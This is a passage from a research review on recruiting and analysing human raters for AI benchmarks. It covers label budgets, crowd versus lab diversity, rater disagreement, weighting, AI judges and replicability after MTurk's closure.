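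They compared several ways of scoring the models. Accuracy measures how often a model's most common answer matches the most common human answer. Total variation compares the full split of answers, so if people split 60/40 on a comment, the model's answers should too. The table shows the smallest budget that worked and the number of labels per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

| Data | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: labels per item |
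|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job-related tweets, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job-related tweets, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

Total variation needs many labels per item because one person's answer can't show how opinion on that item is divided. For accuracy, spreading the labels over more items usually worked better, except on the set with 12 categories, where it takes many answers to find out which category is most common.

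Korn and Welty (2026) summarize this work in *Building better AI benchmarks* and write that researchers often need more than ten raters per item. That is good advice for measuring the range of opinion, but it doesn't apply to most of the accuracy results above. Even for total variation, the best number of raters depends on the statistical method. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence intervals instead of the lowest p-values, one to eight labels per item worked best.

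The most extreme designs would also be poor benchmarks, because 1,000 labels at 120 per item cover only about eight comments, too few to represent the variety of things people write online. The researchers did not collect new labels to test their recommendations, because that would have cost too much.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) had run similar simulations with numerical scores. They found that even five to ten responses per item were too few for many common measures, and that collecting as many as 100 per item could be a better use of a fixed budget.

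Both sets of simulations treat every label as coming from a different person, although real raters usually label many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected this by resampling real labels while keeping track of who gave them. In the toxicity data, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments, the number of labels needed to compare models on accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. For a measure of the average error in the split of answers, it rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of labels per comment rose from nine to 20. Researchers can make this correction only if a dataset records who gave each label, and public benchmarks often omit that information.

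## Is a crowd more culturally and geographically varied than a lab sample?

Recruiting more raters doesn't remove a bias they all share, so a crowd's diversity matters as well as its size. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Pluses and Pitfalls of Online Research* describes the participant pools on platforms such as MTurk and Prolific as more diverse than the undergraduates researchers usually find on campus.

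Crowds tend to include a wider range of ages and occupations than lab samples. Whether they also include more countries and cultures depends on the platform and the settings researchers choose, and a university sample is sometimes more international than a crowd.

### Who comes to a laboratory

Laboratory participants have to live close enough to attend, and students are the easiest people to recruit. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents can simulate research participants, uses 12 well-known behavioural studies from 1946 to 2007. Eleven of them recruited university students, mostly in the United States, Britain, Canada and the Netherlands, and the other recruited people in an American park.

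Online recruitment has not ended this reliance on Western participants. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) cites analyses of two computing conferences, CHI and FAccT, where researchers could recruit online or in a lab. In those analyses, 73% of CHI papers from 2016 to 2020 and 84% of FAccT papers from 2018 to 2022 focused on Western populations.

A local group can still be very international. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), a study of how people judge whether one statement follows from another or from a picture, recruited 22 annotators, 14 of them first-year master's students. After excluding one for poor work, the study had seven native speakers of Italian, five of German, one of both, and eight people with backgrounds in languages such as Arabic, Bengali and Slovenian. But most people in such groups are young, highly educated and good at English, so a Bengali speaker on a European master's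 course may not have much in common with most people in Bangladesh.

### Who is on the platforms?

Prolific had more than 350,000 participants active in the previous 90 days, according to its June update, *What's New* (Osbourne, 2026). Osbourne gave the figure as 245,000 in April, and the July update gave it as 330,000. The June update also lists over 134,000 participants in the United States, 58,000 in Britain, 16,900 in Canada, 6,500 in Spain and 5,000 in Mexico. If these country figures also count people active within 90 days, the United States and Britain supplied about 55% of the pool.

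The size of MTurk's pool was never clear. Amazon advertised more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, but The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) says this number came from product documentation, not a recent count. Moss, Rosenzweig and Litman's *Tapped Out or Barely Tapped* uses CloudResearch records to show that about 85,000 American workers completed studies through the company each year between 2016 and 2019, more than half of them new each year. It also cites an estimate of 100,000 active workers in total, and another that a typical research group could reach fewer than 10,000 in any three months. The last estimate is the most useful for planning an evaluation, because registered workers who never see a task don't make its raters more varied.

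Crowd workers are usually older than laboratory participants, and more of them have jobs. In the gesture experiment by Jonell and colleagues, ages also varied more on MTurk (a standard deviation of 13 years) than in the laboratory (six years). But crowds don't represent the public either. Pew Research Center found in 2016 that American MTurk workers were less racially diverse than the country's working population. Among the 190 Prolific participants in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 89% had jobs and 70% had a degree.

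### A few people do much of the work

In Moss and colleagues' data, 5.7% of MTurk workers completed 42.2% of the tasks, about 12 times as many per person as the other workers. The busiest workers spent more time on the site and were more likely to use software that automatically claimed the best-paid tasks.

If a few people also do most of the ratings within one evaluation, their tastes will dominate the average. If 100 people divided the ratings as unequally as MTurk workers divided the tasks, they would average out differences in taste no better than about 29 people who each did an equal share. (This number is one divided by the sum of everyone's squared share of the ratings.) Researchers can avoid the problem by limiting how many items each person rates. Without a limit, a crowd can be smaller than a laboratory group, as it was in Iskender's summary experiment.

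### How filters narrow the crowd

Researchers rarely open a task to everyone on a platform. Jonell's US-only MTurk group had three nationalities, compared with 16 in the Stockholm laboratory. In *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse* (2025), more than 99% of the crowd annotators were from the United Kingdom, and fewer than 2% were fluent in French, the group's most common language after English.

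Requiring English as a first language has a similar effect. All the annotators in *Annotating Dimensions of Social Perception in Text* (2026) gave English as their primary language. About 95% were born in the United States, Britain or Canada, and 87% spoke only English. The style-vector study, which also required English as a first language, is a partial exception, because 28% of its participants identified with African culture and 62% with Western or European culture. Some of them may have lived in Britain or the United States, so these figures are better evidence of cultural variety than of geographic variety.

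Raters of English text need to read English well, but location is a poor test of this. It excludes fluent readers in Lagos and Delhi and admits anyone in Ohio, however well they read English. A short language test would measure reading ability more directly, although people with less education might find it harder to pass.

Researchers using MTurk commonly filtered workers by work history, requiring 100 completed tasks and a 95% approval rate. According to Moss and colleagues, this excluded about 35% of workers for lack of experience. In two experiments, they found little or no difference in data quality between people with fewer than 50 completed tasks and experienced workers. Their ties to CloudResearch, which sells access to participants, gave them an interest in showing that the pool is large and good. But Karpinska's team, which had no such interest, also found that work-history filters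 did little to improve the quality of story ratings. We don't know whether newcomers were more culturally varied than experienced workers, but excluding them gave the busiest workers a larger share of the tasks.

The subject of the task also affects who does it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) is a collection of human preferences between AI responses, divided into four sets. The table shows the percentage of annotators in five of the many countries involved.

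| Country | General | Science and technology | Coding | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 10.8 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 3.4 |
| India | 2.8 | 2.5 | 19.9 | 0.2 |
| Mexico | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| South Korea | Under 0.05 | None | Under 0.05 | 7.1 |
| China | None | None | None | 12.9 |

A dataset can therefore include annotators from dozens of countries even though very few of them judged the general questions. Anyone who trains or tests a model on the whole collection would get Chinese annotators' preferences only from the multilingual part.

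### Places the large platforms hardly reach

A help page that Prolific published in early 2026 lists 36 countries whose residents can join. None are in Africa, and the only ones in Asia are Israel, Japan and South Korea. Prolific has been expanding. In October 2025, it announced just over 1,000 new participants from eight countries, including India, Egypt, Indonesia and Vietnam, but they are less than 1% of a pool of more than 300,000. By April 2026, it had opened in five more countries, including Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

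People elsewhere can join a waiting list. Prolific sends invitations according to supply and demand for particular demographics and skills, so waits range from a few hours to months. This may preserve gaps in the pool. If researchers seldom ask for Kenyan raters, the platform has little reason to admit them, and researchers then find few Kenyans to recruit.

Language coverage is uneven too. In July 2026, Osbourne counted more than 1,520 verified specialists in Spanish, but about 265 in Telugu, 180 in Tamil and 35 in Gujarati, all languages with tens of millions of speakers. Prolific also requires its language specialists to have at least upper-intermediate English. This excludes Gujarati speakers who know no English, who might be the best judges of whether a chatbot's Gujarati is useful to people who depend on it.

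Some other companies have wider reach. UXtweak recruits people to test websites and apps, and its *How big is the User Panel pool?* lists 5,244 recently active panel members in Bangladesh, 3,412 in Algeria and 2,933 in Ethiopia. Researchers can also hire people through a contractor, as *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), which evaluates AI agents that operate computers, did. Its annotators came from India (56%), Nigeria (24%), Brazil, Pakistan and Ethiopia. The project aimed to cover a range of computer habits, but the contractor generally looked for graduates. Even in the "non-technical" group, 40% had an engineering degree, so many of the raters probably used computers in similar ways despite living on three continents.

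For tasks that need local knowledge, researchers often recruit people directly. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender, paid three nationals each from India, Kenya and Nigeria as short-term consultants. Together, the three Kenyans knew Swahili, Sheng, Kikuyu, Kamba and Luo. *CulturALL* (2026) used 15 volunteers from universities and industrial laboratories to cover 14 languages, including Kazakh, Khmer and Belarusian. Direct recruitment reaches languages that are scarce on platforms, but one Kazakh speaker can't show how Kazakh speakers differ. Four of the languages in *CulturALL*, including Spanish and English, had only a Chinese annotator who had studied the language.

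Small national groups can also be unbalanced in gender and age. *JuICE* (2026), a test of whether AI judges notice cultural errors, recruited 44 native speakers from four countries. Of the 14 Bangladeshis, 13 were men and ten were 24 or younger. Of the ten South Koreans, nine were women and eight were 24 or younger. If these two groups disagreed, gender could be the cause as easily as nationality.

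### When the missing people are native speakers

Platforms can also help researchers who want a particular group rather than a varied one. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (Hartmann, November 2026) compared how well language models and people interpret "they" in 174 Reddit comments. The task was to decide whether each "they" meant several people, an unspecified person (as in "any driver who loses their keys") or one particular person. Each human annotator judged 48 comments.

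Hartmann began with seven students at the University of Zurich who had done well in linguistics. Nearly all the students available there spoke English as a second language, whereas experts in experiments like this are usually native speakers. Hartmann therefore recruited 66 native speakers through Prolific, 41 of whom had listed "English language" as a skill. This added people from the world's largest English-speaking countries, who are hard to recruit at a Swiss university.

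Hartmann wanted only women aged 20 to 27, because earlier research suggests that young women lead many changes in language and are more likely to use singular "they". Even Prolific's large pool had too few such women for the study to require a linguistics degree as well. For example, if half of 200,000 native speakers are women, a sixth of those women are the right age and 1% of that group have the right degree, only about 170 people qualify, and many of them will never see the study.

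The students labelled 80.8% of comments correctly, compared with 68.5% for the Prolific participants who claimed skill in English language and 69.0% for the others. The difference between students and crowd was not statistically significant (p = 0.10), which is unsurprising with only seven students. The comparison is also weak evidence about native and second-language speakers in general, because Hartmann chose the students for their performance in linguistics, while the Prolific participants described their own skills. Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English.

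Hartmann calculates that 100 judgements cost $41 from the skilled crowd and $69 from the students, and that the crowd's cost rises to $93 after discarding 23 of its 41 people for poor performance. But the same filter kept only two of the seven students, and applying it to them would raise their cost to about $240. The study therefore doesn't show that local students are cheaper.

### From a varied sample to a representative one

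A sample can be varied without being representative. To represent a population, it must include each group in the same proportion as the population does, and the people chosen from each group must be typical of it. Jonell's participants in Stockholm had 16 nationalities but did not represent any particular population. A sample drawn entirely from Britain could represent Britain well and still be a poor guide to what people in India want from a chatbot. Researchers therefore need to decide whose opinion they want to measure before they can judge a sample.

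Researchers can improve the proportions by setting quotas, which reserve a fixed number of places for each group. Prolific lets researchers choose their own quotas, such as 30% of participants from Spain and 70% from France. It also offers samples matched to the British or American census on characteristics such as age and gender. Quotas control only the characteristics that researchers specify, so a sample with the right mix of ages and genders may still contain too many graduates or too many people who use AI every day.

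The other way is to weight the ratings after collecting them. Suppose 40% of a population has a degree, but 70% of the 1,000 raters do. Graduates choose system A 70% of the time and everyone else chooses it 50% of the time, so the unweighted result is 64% for A. Weighting multiplies each graduate's vote by 0.4/0.7, or 0.57, and each non-graduate's vote by 0.6/0.3, or 2. The result falls to 58%, which is what the population would choose if the raters in each group were typical. The weighted result is less precise, with 1,000 weighted votes giving about the same precision as 700 unweighted ones.

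Weighting works badly when a group is very small. To make women count for half of the Bangladeshi group in *JuICE*, its one woman would need a weight of 7, and her opinion would stand for that of all Bangladeshi women. If a group is missing, weighting can't restore it. Even with large samples, *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* found that weights could recover the average effect of an experiment but not how the effect differed between groups. It also found that the more representative platforms tended to supply less valid answers, partly because more of their participants used phones. Two simple attention checks improved validity without making the samples less representative.

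A more varied sample may also produce lower agreement. *Collect, Measure, Repeat* (Inel, Draws and Aroyo, 2023) analyses a facial expression task in which agreement was 0.13 in an international pool and between 0.23 and 0.50 in pools from single cities. Researchers who select for high agreement may therefore undo their efforts to recruit widely. Readers often can't tell whether this has happened, because few papers report raters' backgrounds, even though Kunilovskaya and colleagues consider this information particularly important for interpreting subjective judgements.

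Crowdsourcing is likely to reduce cultural and geographic bias when researchers recruit in several countries, balance the groups within each country and limit how much each person rates. A crowd restricted to experienced workers in the United States will probably have a wider range of ages than a laboratory group, but it may well be less international. For raters from most of Africa and South Asia, local recruitment or a specialist contractor is currently better than a European laboratory or Prolific's general pool.

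## Is disagreement between raters error or a real difference of view?

A varied group of raters will often agree less than a uniform one. Whether this is a weakness of crowdsourcing depends on why the raters disagree. If the extra disagreement comes from mistakes and guesses, a laboratory with higher agreement has better data. But if it comes from settled opinions, a uniform group may agree more only because it leaves out the people who would have objected.

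Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, asked people in the United States to judge whether a chatbot's replies were safe. In one of the 350 conversations, the user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot responds cheerfully. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, report that 70% of the 23 Black raters called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. A panel of only White raters would probably not have judged the conversation unsafe.

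But people also disagreed a lot within each group. On whether the conversation was unsafe, two randomly chosen White raters would agree about 54% of the time, two Black raters 58%, and a White and a Black rater 44%. Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and chance alone would produce a few gaps this large among 350 conversations, so this one example isn't enough to show that the differences are real.

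### Asking the same person again

Having raters score the same items twice helps show whether they are guessing or applying a settled standard. In *ReproHum*, by van Miltenburg, Braggaar and colleagues (2024), ten people rated the fluency of computer-written definitions on a four-point scale. One rater's scores correlated with the other nine people's at only about 0.52 on average, the lowest figure in the group. (The paper gives 0.47, apparently because it divides the sum by ten instead of nine.) This rater had mistakenly scored three lists of 30 definitions twice, and the consistency between the two attempts was 0.85.

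Noise alone can't easily explain both figures. If all ten people had the same standard and were as consistent as this rater, their scores would correlate with one another at about 0.85 too. Dividing 0.52 by 0.85 gives 0.61, a rough estimate of how closely this rater's settled standard matched the others' after allowing for slips. (This assumes that the 0.85 is a correlation and that the others were equally consistent.)

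The raters' comments suggest where their standards differed. One definition of "etchplain" read, in full, "See etchplain." One rater thought this was cheating and marked it down, while others gave it credit as a fluent sentence. The instructions included examples of fluent writing but no definition of fluency, so both readings were reasonable.

Raters who give the same answer when an item is repeated may still be wrong. They may remember their first answer, and someone who misunderstands the instructions will probably misunderstand them both times.

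### Comparing agreement within and between groups

If people with a similar background share a view, they should agree more with each other than with outsiders. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) calculated Krippendorff's alpha within each group of DICES raters, and a similar score for pairs of one member and one outsider. The first score divided by the second is above 1 if members agree more among themselves.

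To test whether a ratio could be due to chance, they shuffled the demographic profiles among the raters many times and recalculated the ratio each time. This keeps each person's ratings together, so the test doesn't treat ratings from the same person as independent.

| Group | Raters | Agreement within the group | Agreement with outsiders | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latine | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.14 |
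| Black | 23 | 0.193 | 0.181 | 1.06 |
| Multiracial | 13 | 0.153 | 0.168 | 0.92 |
| White | 25 | 0.145 | 0.159 | 0.91 |
| Asian | 21 | 0.145 | 0.166 | 0.87 |
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Age and gender alone made no significant difference. Among the racial groups, only the Latine ratio differed significantly from chance. White men had the highest ratio of any combination of race and gender, and the only one that stayed significant after correction for the number of tests, but there were only nine of them.

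The group effects are small next to the disagreement within groups. Even Latine raters, who agreed with each other more than any other racial group, had an alpha of only 0.215. But these scores are averages over all 350 conversations, and only about 22% were about race. A large difference on a few conversations, such as the lynching example, would barely change the average.

The ratio can also mislead when some groups are more careful than others. Mistakes reduce agreement, and two raters from a careless group will usually make more of them than a mixed pair will. A careless group will therefore tend to have a ratio below 1 even if its members share a view, and an unusually careful group will tend to have a ratio above 1. The low ratio for Asian women could come from a few careless raters among the nine or from real differences of view among them.

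Where raters live may matter more than race does among raters in one country. Prabhakaran and colleagues ran the same analysis on ratings by about 4,300 people in 21 countries, though these people rated offensive social media comments rather than AI outputs. The ratios were significant for sub-Saharan Africa (1.36), North America (1.31) and Western Europe (1.22).

### Splitting the variation between items, raters and groups

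A mixed model estimates several sources of variation at once. Applied to safety ratings, it has roughly this form:

rating = overall average + conversation effect + rater effect + group effects + remainder

The conversation effect is high for conversations that most people consider unsafe, and the rater effect is high for people who call many conversations unsafe. Homan and colleagues fitted models like this to about 101,000 judgements of 1,340 conversations by 252 people in the United States and India, including the DICES raters above. In the simplest version, which had no demographic information, conversations and raters together accounted for 59% of the variation, with raters contributing nearly as much as conversations.

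The other 41% includes real reactions as well as noise. A rater may react strongly to one conversation because of a personal experience, but if they rate it only once, the model can't distinguish that reaction from a mistake. Having raters score the same conversation more than once would separate the two.

A second version added race, gender, age, education and the phase of data collection. The table shows that version's estimates as probabilities, starting from a conversation that a typical White rater (or, in the last row, a typical man) would have a 33% chance of calling unsafe.

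| Who rates it instead | Chance of "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| Someone from the same group, one standard deviation more cautious | 68% |
| Someone from the same group, one standard deviation more lenient | 9% |
| A typical South Asian rater | 75% |
| A typical East Asian rater | 14% |
| A typical Black rater | 38% |
| A typical woman | 41% |

The estimates for Black raters and for women are uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference. The gap between South Asian and White raters is larger than the standard deviation between individuals, so background can matter a great deal. Because many of the South Asian raters probably lived in India, the gap may reflect country as well as ethnicity. Homan and colleagues emphasise combinations such as race with gender, but adding these to the model improved its predictions only slightly.

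The first two rows may matter most when choosing between a laboratory and a crowd. Two people of the same race, gender, age group and education can differ greatly in how cautious they are, so a demographically uniform laboratory group will still contain plenty of disagreement. But it will miss differences in the average between populations. An American laboratory could measure the spread of American opinion well and still be unable to detect that the average in India is different.

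In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), people labelled tweets as sexist or not. Differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation, and demographics and everything else accounted for the remaining 8%. Yet the odds of raters from Africa calling a tweet sexist were 0.06 times those of the comparison group. A gap that large can account for little of the total variation if few of the raters belong to the group. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) suggests that individual preferences may matter more than demographic groups in some datasets but not in others.

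### Do people disagree about the same items?

Disagreement on clear items is a better sign of noise than disagreement overall, because attentive raters also disagree on ambiguous items, while random clicking produces disagreement even on clear ones. Suppose every attentive rater says yes to a clear item, but 30% of the raters click yes or no at random. The split will be 85 to 15, and two raters will differ about 26% of the time. On an item that divides attentive raters evenly, two raters will differ half the time with or without the random clickers.

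*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* tested whether crowd workers disagree about the same texts as other readers. It used 14 political science tasks, such as deciding whether a text concerns taxes. Three political science PhD students, who were also the paper's authors, labelled 100 texts per task, as did 13 language models. Crowd workers then labelled 20 texts per task, ten on which the models had agreed most and ten on which they had agreed least.

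Disagreement here is the chance that two randomly chosen answers differ, which for a yes/no question ranges from 0 to 50%. Among the crowd workers, it was 14 percentage points higher on texts where the models disagreed than on texts where they agreed, and 10 points higher on texts where the three students disagreed than on texts where they were unanimous. Many of the workers must have been reading the texts, because workers who clicked at random would have disagreed equally on both kinds.

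But the crowd's agreement with the students stayed low even on the seven tasks where the students agreed best with one another (an average alpha of 0.61). Ambiguity can't fully explain this, and carelessness probably contributed. The students may also have shared knowledge the crowd lacked, since they were trained in political science and were writing a paper together, although they had no training or discussion on the tasks themselves. The study shows that crowd workers respond to ambiguity and also differ from the students for other reasons, but it doesn't show how much of that difference is noise.

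Some disagreement comes from vague instructions rather than from slips or differences in values. On one task, the students wrote clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, then labelled the same texts again. Their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. They may have improved partly because they had written the new rules themselves and seen the texts before. Even so, the first score probably didn't reflect deep political differences.

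*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that how much people disagreed about a text was by far the strongest predictor of whether a language model would agree with a given person. The person's gender, race and education mattered much less. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that gives one answer can match at most 60% of people when they split 60 to 40, whatever caused the split. So the result doesn't show that people disagreed because the text was unclear.

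### Methods that assume one true answer

Researchers often reduce several ratings to one label, most simply by majority vote. According to Inel and colleagues, this method rests on the assumption that each item has only one correct interpretation. If that assumption is false, or if the question needs knowledge that few raters have, the vote can discard a good answer that only a minority gave.

Dawid and Skene published a more sophisticated method in 1979. It also assumes that every item has one true label, and that each rater has a fixed chance of giving each answer when a particular label is true. Nobody knows the labels or the error rates at the start, so the method estimates them in turn:

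1. Guess the true labels, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each rater's answers with those guesses to estimate the rater's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability of each label, giving more weight to raters with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

Suppose one rater, who is right 95% of the time, calls a reply unsafe, and two raters who are right 60% of the time call it safe. If both labels were equally likely beforehand, the odds of "unsafe" are (0.95/0.05) × (0.4/0.6)², or about 8.4 to 1. The method would therefore put the probability of "unsafe" at 89%, even though most of the raters chose "safe".

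This is useful when there is a fact to find, such as whether a summary gives the same date as its source, but it suits questions of taste or values poorly. If 70 raters share one standard and 30 consistently apply another, the method will usually treat the majority's standard as the truth and the minority's as error. The output then looks like a set of corrected labels and doesn't show that 30 raters held a different view. MACE, the method that Zhang, Mille and colleagues used to filter summary raters, has the same weakness.

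Screening can treat disagreement as error. The DICES researchers removed 19 of their original 123 American raters, mainly for working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. In the larger dataset, Homan and colleagues also looked for people who disagreed with others unusually often, although they inspected each person's answers before removing anyone. Screening for frequent disagreement could exclude a careful person with rare opinions. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere beliefs from rater error needs more work.

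Safety experts at the company that built DICES also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse happened. With 104 raters per conversation, random mistakes should rarely change a clear majority, and they wouldn't favour one direction so strongly. The experts seem to have applied a stricter standard, perhaps because they write the company's rating guidelines or because they recognised dangers that lay readers missed, but the ratings don't show which group was right.

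### Preferences across countries

DICES is about safety, and most of its detailed analysis covers raters in one country. Two larger projects collected general preferences between chatbot responses in several countries.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers through Prolific. Participants described their background and values, held conversations with language models, and rated the responses. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up on personalised models, reports that they came from 75 countries. The sample includes 300 people from Britain and 300 from the United States, with each group matched to its country's census on age, gender and ethnicity. That leaves about 900 people for the other countries, an average of at most about 12 each, which is too few to describe opinion in most of them.

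PRISM links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can study how preferences vary with background. But participants wrote their own prompts, and only one person rated the responses to each. If a Brazilian and a Canadian give different scores, they may have different tastes, or they may have asked about different things and received answers of different quality. PRISM therefore can't directly measure how much people disagree about the same output.

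*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by giving people the same prompts. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and chose the best of four responses. For most prompts, the researchers had written or selected three of the responses to reflect different values, such as one traditional, one secular and one balanced.

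People's choices varied widely in all five countries. Most people's average scores were near the balanced position, but each country had a substantial share of people leaning towards each combination of values. A sample from one country would therefore capture a wide range of preferences, which is consistent with the large individual differences in the safety ratings.

Some of that spread must be noise. Each person's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rests on only about seven prompts if the researchers split the relevant prompts evenly between the two pairs of values. People who picked at random among the three prepared responses would also have scores centred on the balanced position, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and roughly a third of them would appear to lean noticeably one way. Checking how well people's choices on half of the prompts predict their choices on the other half would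 show how much of the spread is stable.

The amount of disagreement also depends on which outputs people see. The 21 language models in the study mostly gave secular, individualistic answers in English. In 60% to 80% of cases, four responses from the same model included no traditional answer, or none emphasising security. Raters who care about those values cannot express them if all the options are alike, so a benchmark can hide real differences even when its raters are very diverse.

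The same team then built Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare individuals on identical choices. The typical annotator took part in 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, which makes it easier to tell a stable preference from an occasional mistake.

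### When a model matches the crowd better than its members do

AI judges complicate the question, because a model can be closer to average opinion than most people are. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, for example by asking for missing information or leaving major decisions to the user. The language model o3 scored the assistants' responses. To check its scores, 468 Prolific workers assessed 900 of the responses, with about five people per response.

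The alpha between o3 and the average human score was 0.583, compared with 0.320 between a single worker and the average of the other workers. Sturgeon and colleagues take this as evidence that AI judges compare well with crowd workers.

The comparison shows that one crowd worker's score is a poor substitute for the average of several. It doesn't show that crowd workers are careless, because a single score reflects both the worker's mistakes and their opinions, and either would move it away from the average.

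If we treat the alphas as correlations, 0.320 roughly implies that two single workers' scores correlate at only about 0.20. A judge whose scores exactly matched the average opinion of the whole population would then correlate at about 0.75 with the average of five workers. So o3 was well above a typical worker but below the best possible score, and it could have beaten most individuals by giving middle-of-the-road answers.

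An AI judge can match the average opinion and still be wrong. When Sturgeon and colleagues inspected cases where o3 and the crowd workers disagreed, they tended to side with o3, and they suggest that the workers may have lacked time or knowledge. But they had written the scoring rules that o3 applied, so their agreement with it is not independent evidence that o3 was right. They also say that crowd workers are not a source of ground truth on these questions. An AI judge could reasonably estimate the average opinion, but it doesn't show how widely people differ from that average.

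### Reporting more than the average

Readers can't check any of this if an evaluation publishes only an average or a majority label. For the lynching conversation, the full split of 61 unsafe, 35 safe and eight unsure is more useful than "unsafe" or "59% unsafe", though both are true. Authors can report the full split for each item, or at least how often raters were closely divided.

Where raters' backgrounds might affect their ratings, results by group should appear beside the average, along with the number of people in each group. The 70% for Black raters and 36% for White raters each have a 95% margin of error of about 19 points, so a reader who sees only the percentages will greatly overestimate their precision. When an evaluation compares systems, the most important group result is whether any sizeable group ranks them differently.

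Researchers can't test every possible grouping, and those who try will find some differences by chance. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest having a broad pool of raters rate a first batch, using those ratings to find which rater characteristics matter for the task, and then recruiting with those characteristics in mind.

Individual ratings are more valuable than any summary of them, as long as each carries an anonymous rater number, as in DICES, PRISM and Community Alignment. An older preference dataset by Bai and colleagues has 169,352 comparisons from 115 people but doesn't record who made which, so nobody can use it to separate harsh raters from bad responses. Dataset creators can also describe their raters in a standard format. *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) includes a field for rater demographics and uses DICES as an example.

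Researchers can have each person rate a few items twice and report how often the answers match. They should also say how many people they excluded and why, and give the main result with and without those people, so readers can see whether excluding them removed noise or changed the result.

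## Why does replicability count in favour of crowdsourcing for benchmarks?

Published ratings cover only the systems that existed when researchers collected them. A benchmark also has to score systems that other teams build later, and the new scores must be comparable with the old ones, so some researchers choose a crowd even when they expect cleaner data from a laboratory.

*A Hierarchical Latent Variable Encoder-Decoder Model for Generating Dialogues* (2016) introduced a model that continued Twitter conversations. The researchers asked MTurk workers to choose between its replies and those of three other systems. They accepted that laboratory experiments usually have less noise and higher agreement, but preferred MTurk because its pool of raters is larger and more varied, and because experiments there are "easier to replicate, which we believe is important for benchmarking future research".

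Set out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Later teams must be able to score new systems in a way that is comparable with the earlier scores.
2. With human ratings, this takes raters whom anyone can recruit in the same way, a task that researchers can share as files, and a rerun that is cheap and fast.
3. An online platform offers all three, whereas a laboratory's participants, room and staff belong to one place.
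4. Researchers can reduce noise by adding raters, but nobody can recreate a local sample somewhere else.
5. A benchmark should therefore use a crowd and pay for the extra raters.

Replicability favours crowdsourcing mainly because noise in crowd ratings is easier to correct than a laboratory's local sample is to reproduce. Researchers can calculate in advance how many more raters they need to offset noise, but a team in Toronto can't recruit Jonell's Stockholm participants. Deriu and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Jurčíček and others which suggested that, with enough crowd workers, a crowdsourced dialogue evaluation is as good as one in a laboratory.

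Adding raters helps only if researchers recruit enough of them. The Twitter experiment collected 5,363 preferences in 69 tasks of 70 to 90 examples each. Those numbers are consistent with one person per task, which would mean at most 69 raters, about as many as Iskender's laboratory had.

Surveys of the field tend to make only parts of this argument. Celikyilmaz and colleagues favour online studies mainly for their speed, cost and range of raters. They suggest that one shared service run every team's human evaluation to make results comparable. Deriu and colleagues list repeatability among the requirements for a good evaluation, but use it to argue for automation, because human ratings are "not necessarily repeatable".

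### Can another team recruit the same raters?

MTurk closed in September 2026, so nobody can now rerun the Twitter experiment on the platform that the researchers chose for its replicability.

A platform's pool of workers also changes while the platform is open. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges and strategies for running controlled crowdsourcing experiments*, collected 6,993 judgements from 631 workers on the platform Figure Eight. The workers were classifying texts, not rating AI outputs. Between two runs of the same task, decision time fell from 24 seconds to 14, even among people new to the study. Three countries (Venezuela, Egypt and Ukraine) supplied 48% of the judgements. The mix of countries also varies with the time of day, because workers are in different time zones.

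Researchers can control much of this. Ramírez, Baez and colleagues recommend spreading runs over different hours and several weeks, limiting each country's share and blocking people who have already taken part. Another team can follow the same rules if the first team publishes them.

When a platform closes, the next team has to recruit elsewhere and have the new raters score some of the old systems alongside the new ones. If the old systems keep their order, the new raters are probably an adequate substitute. If they don't, the old and new scores can't go in one ranking. A laboratory could do the same, but it would have to pay for the room and staff each time and would probably take longer, as Iskender's did.

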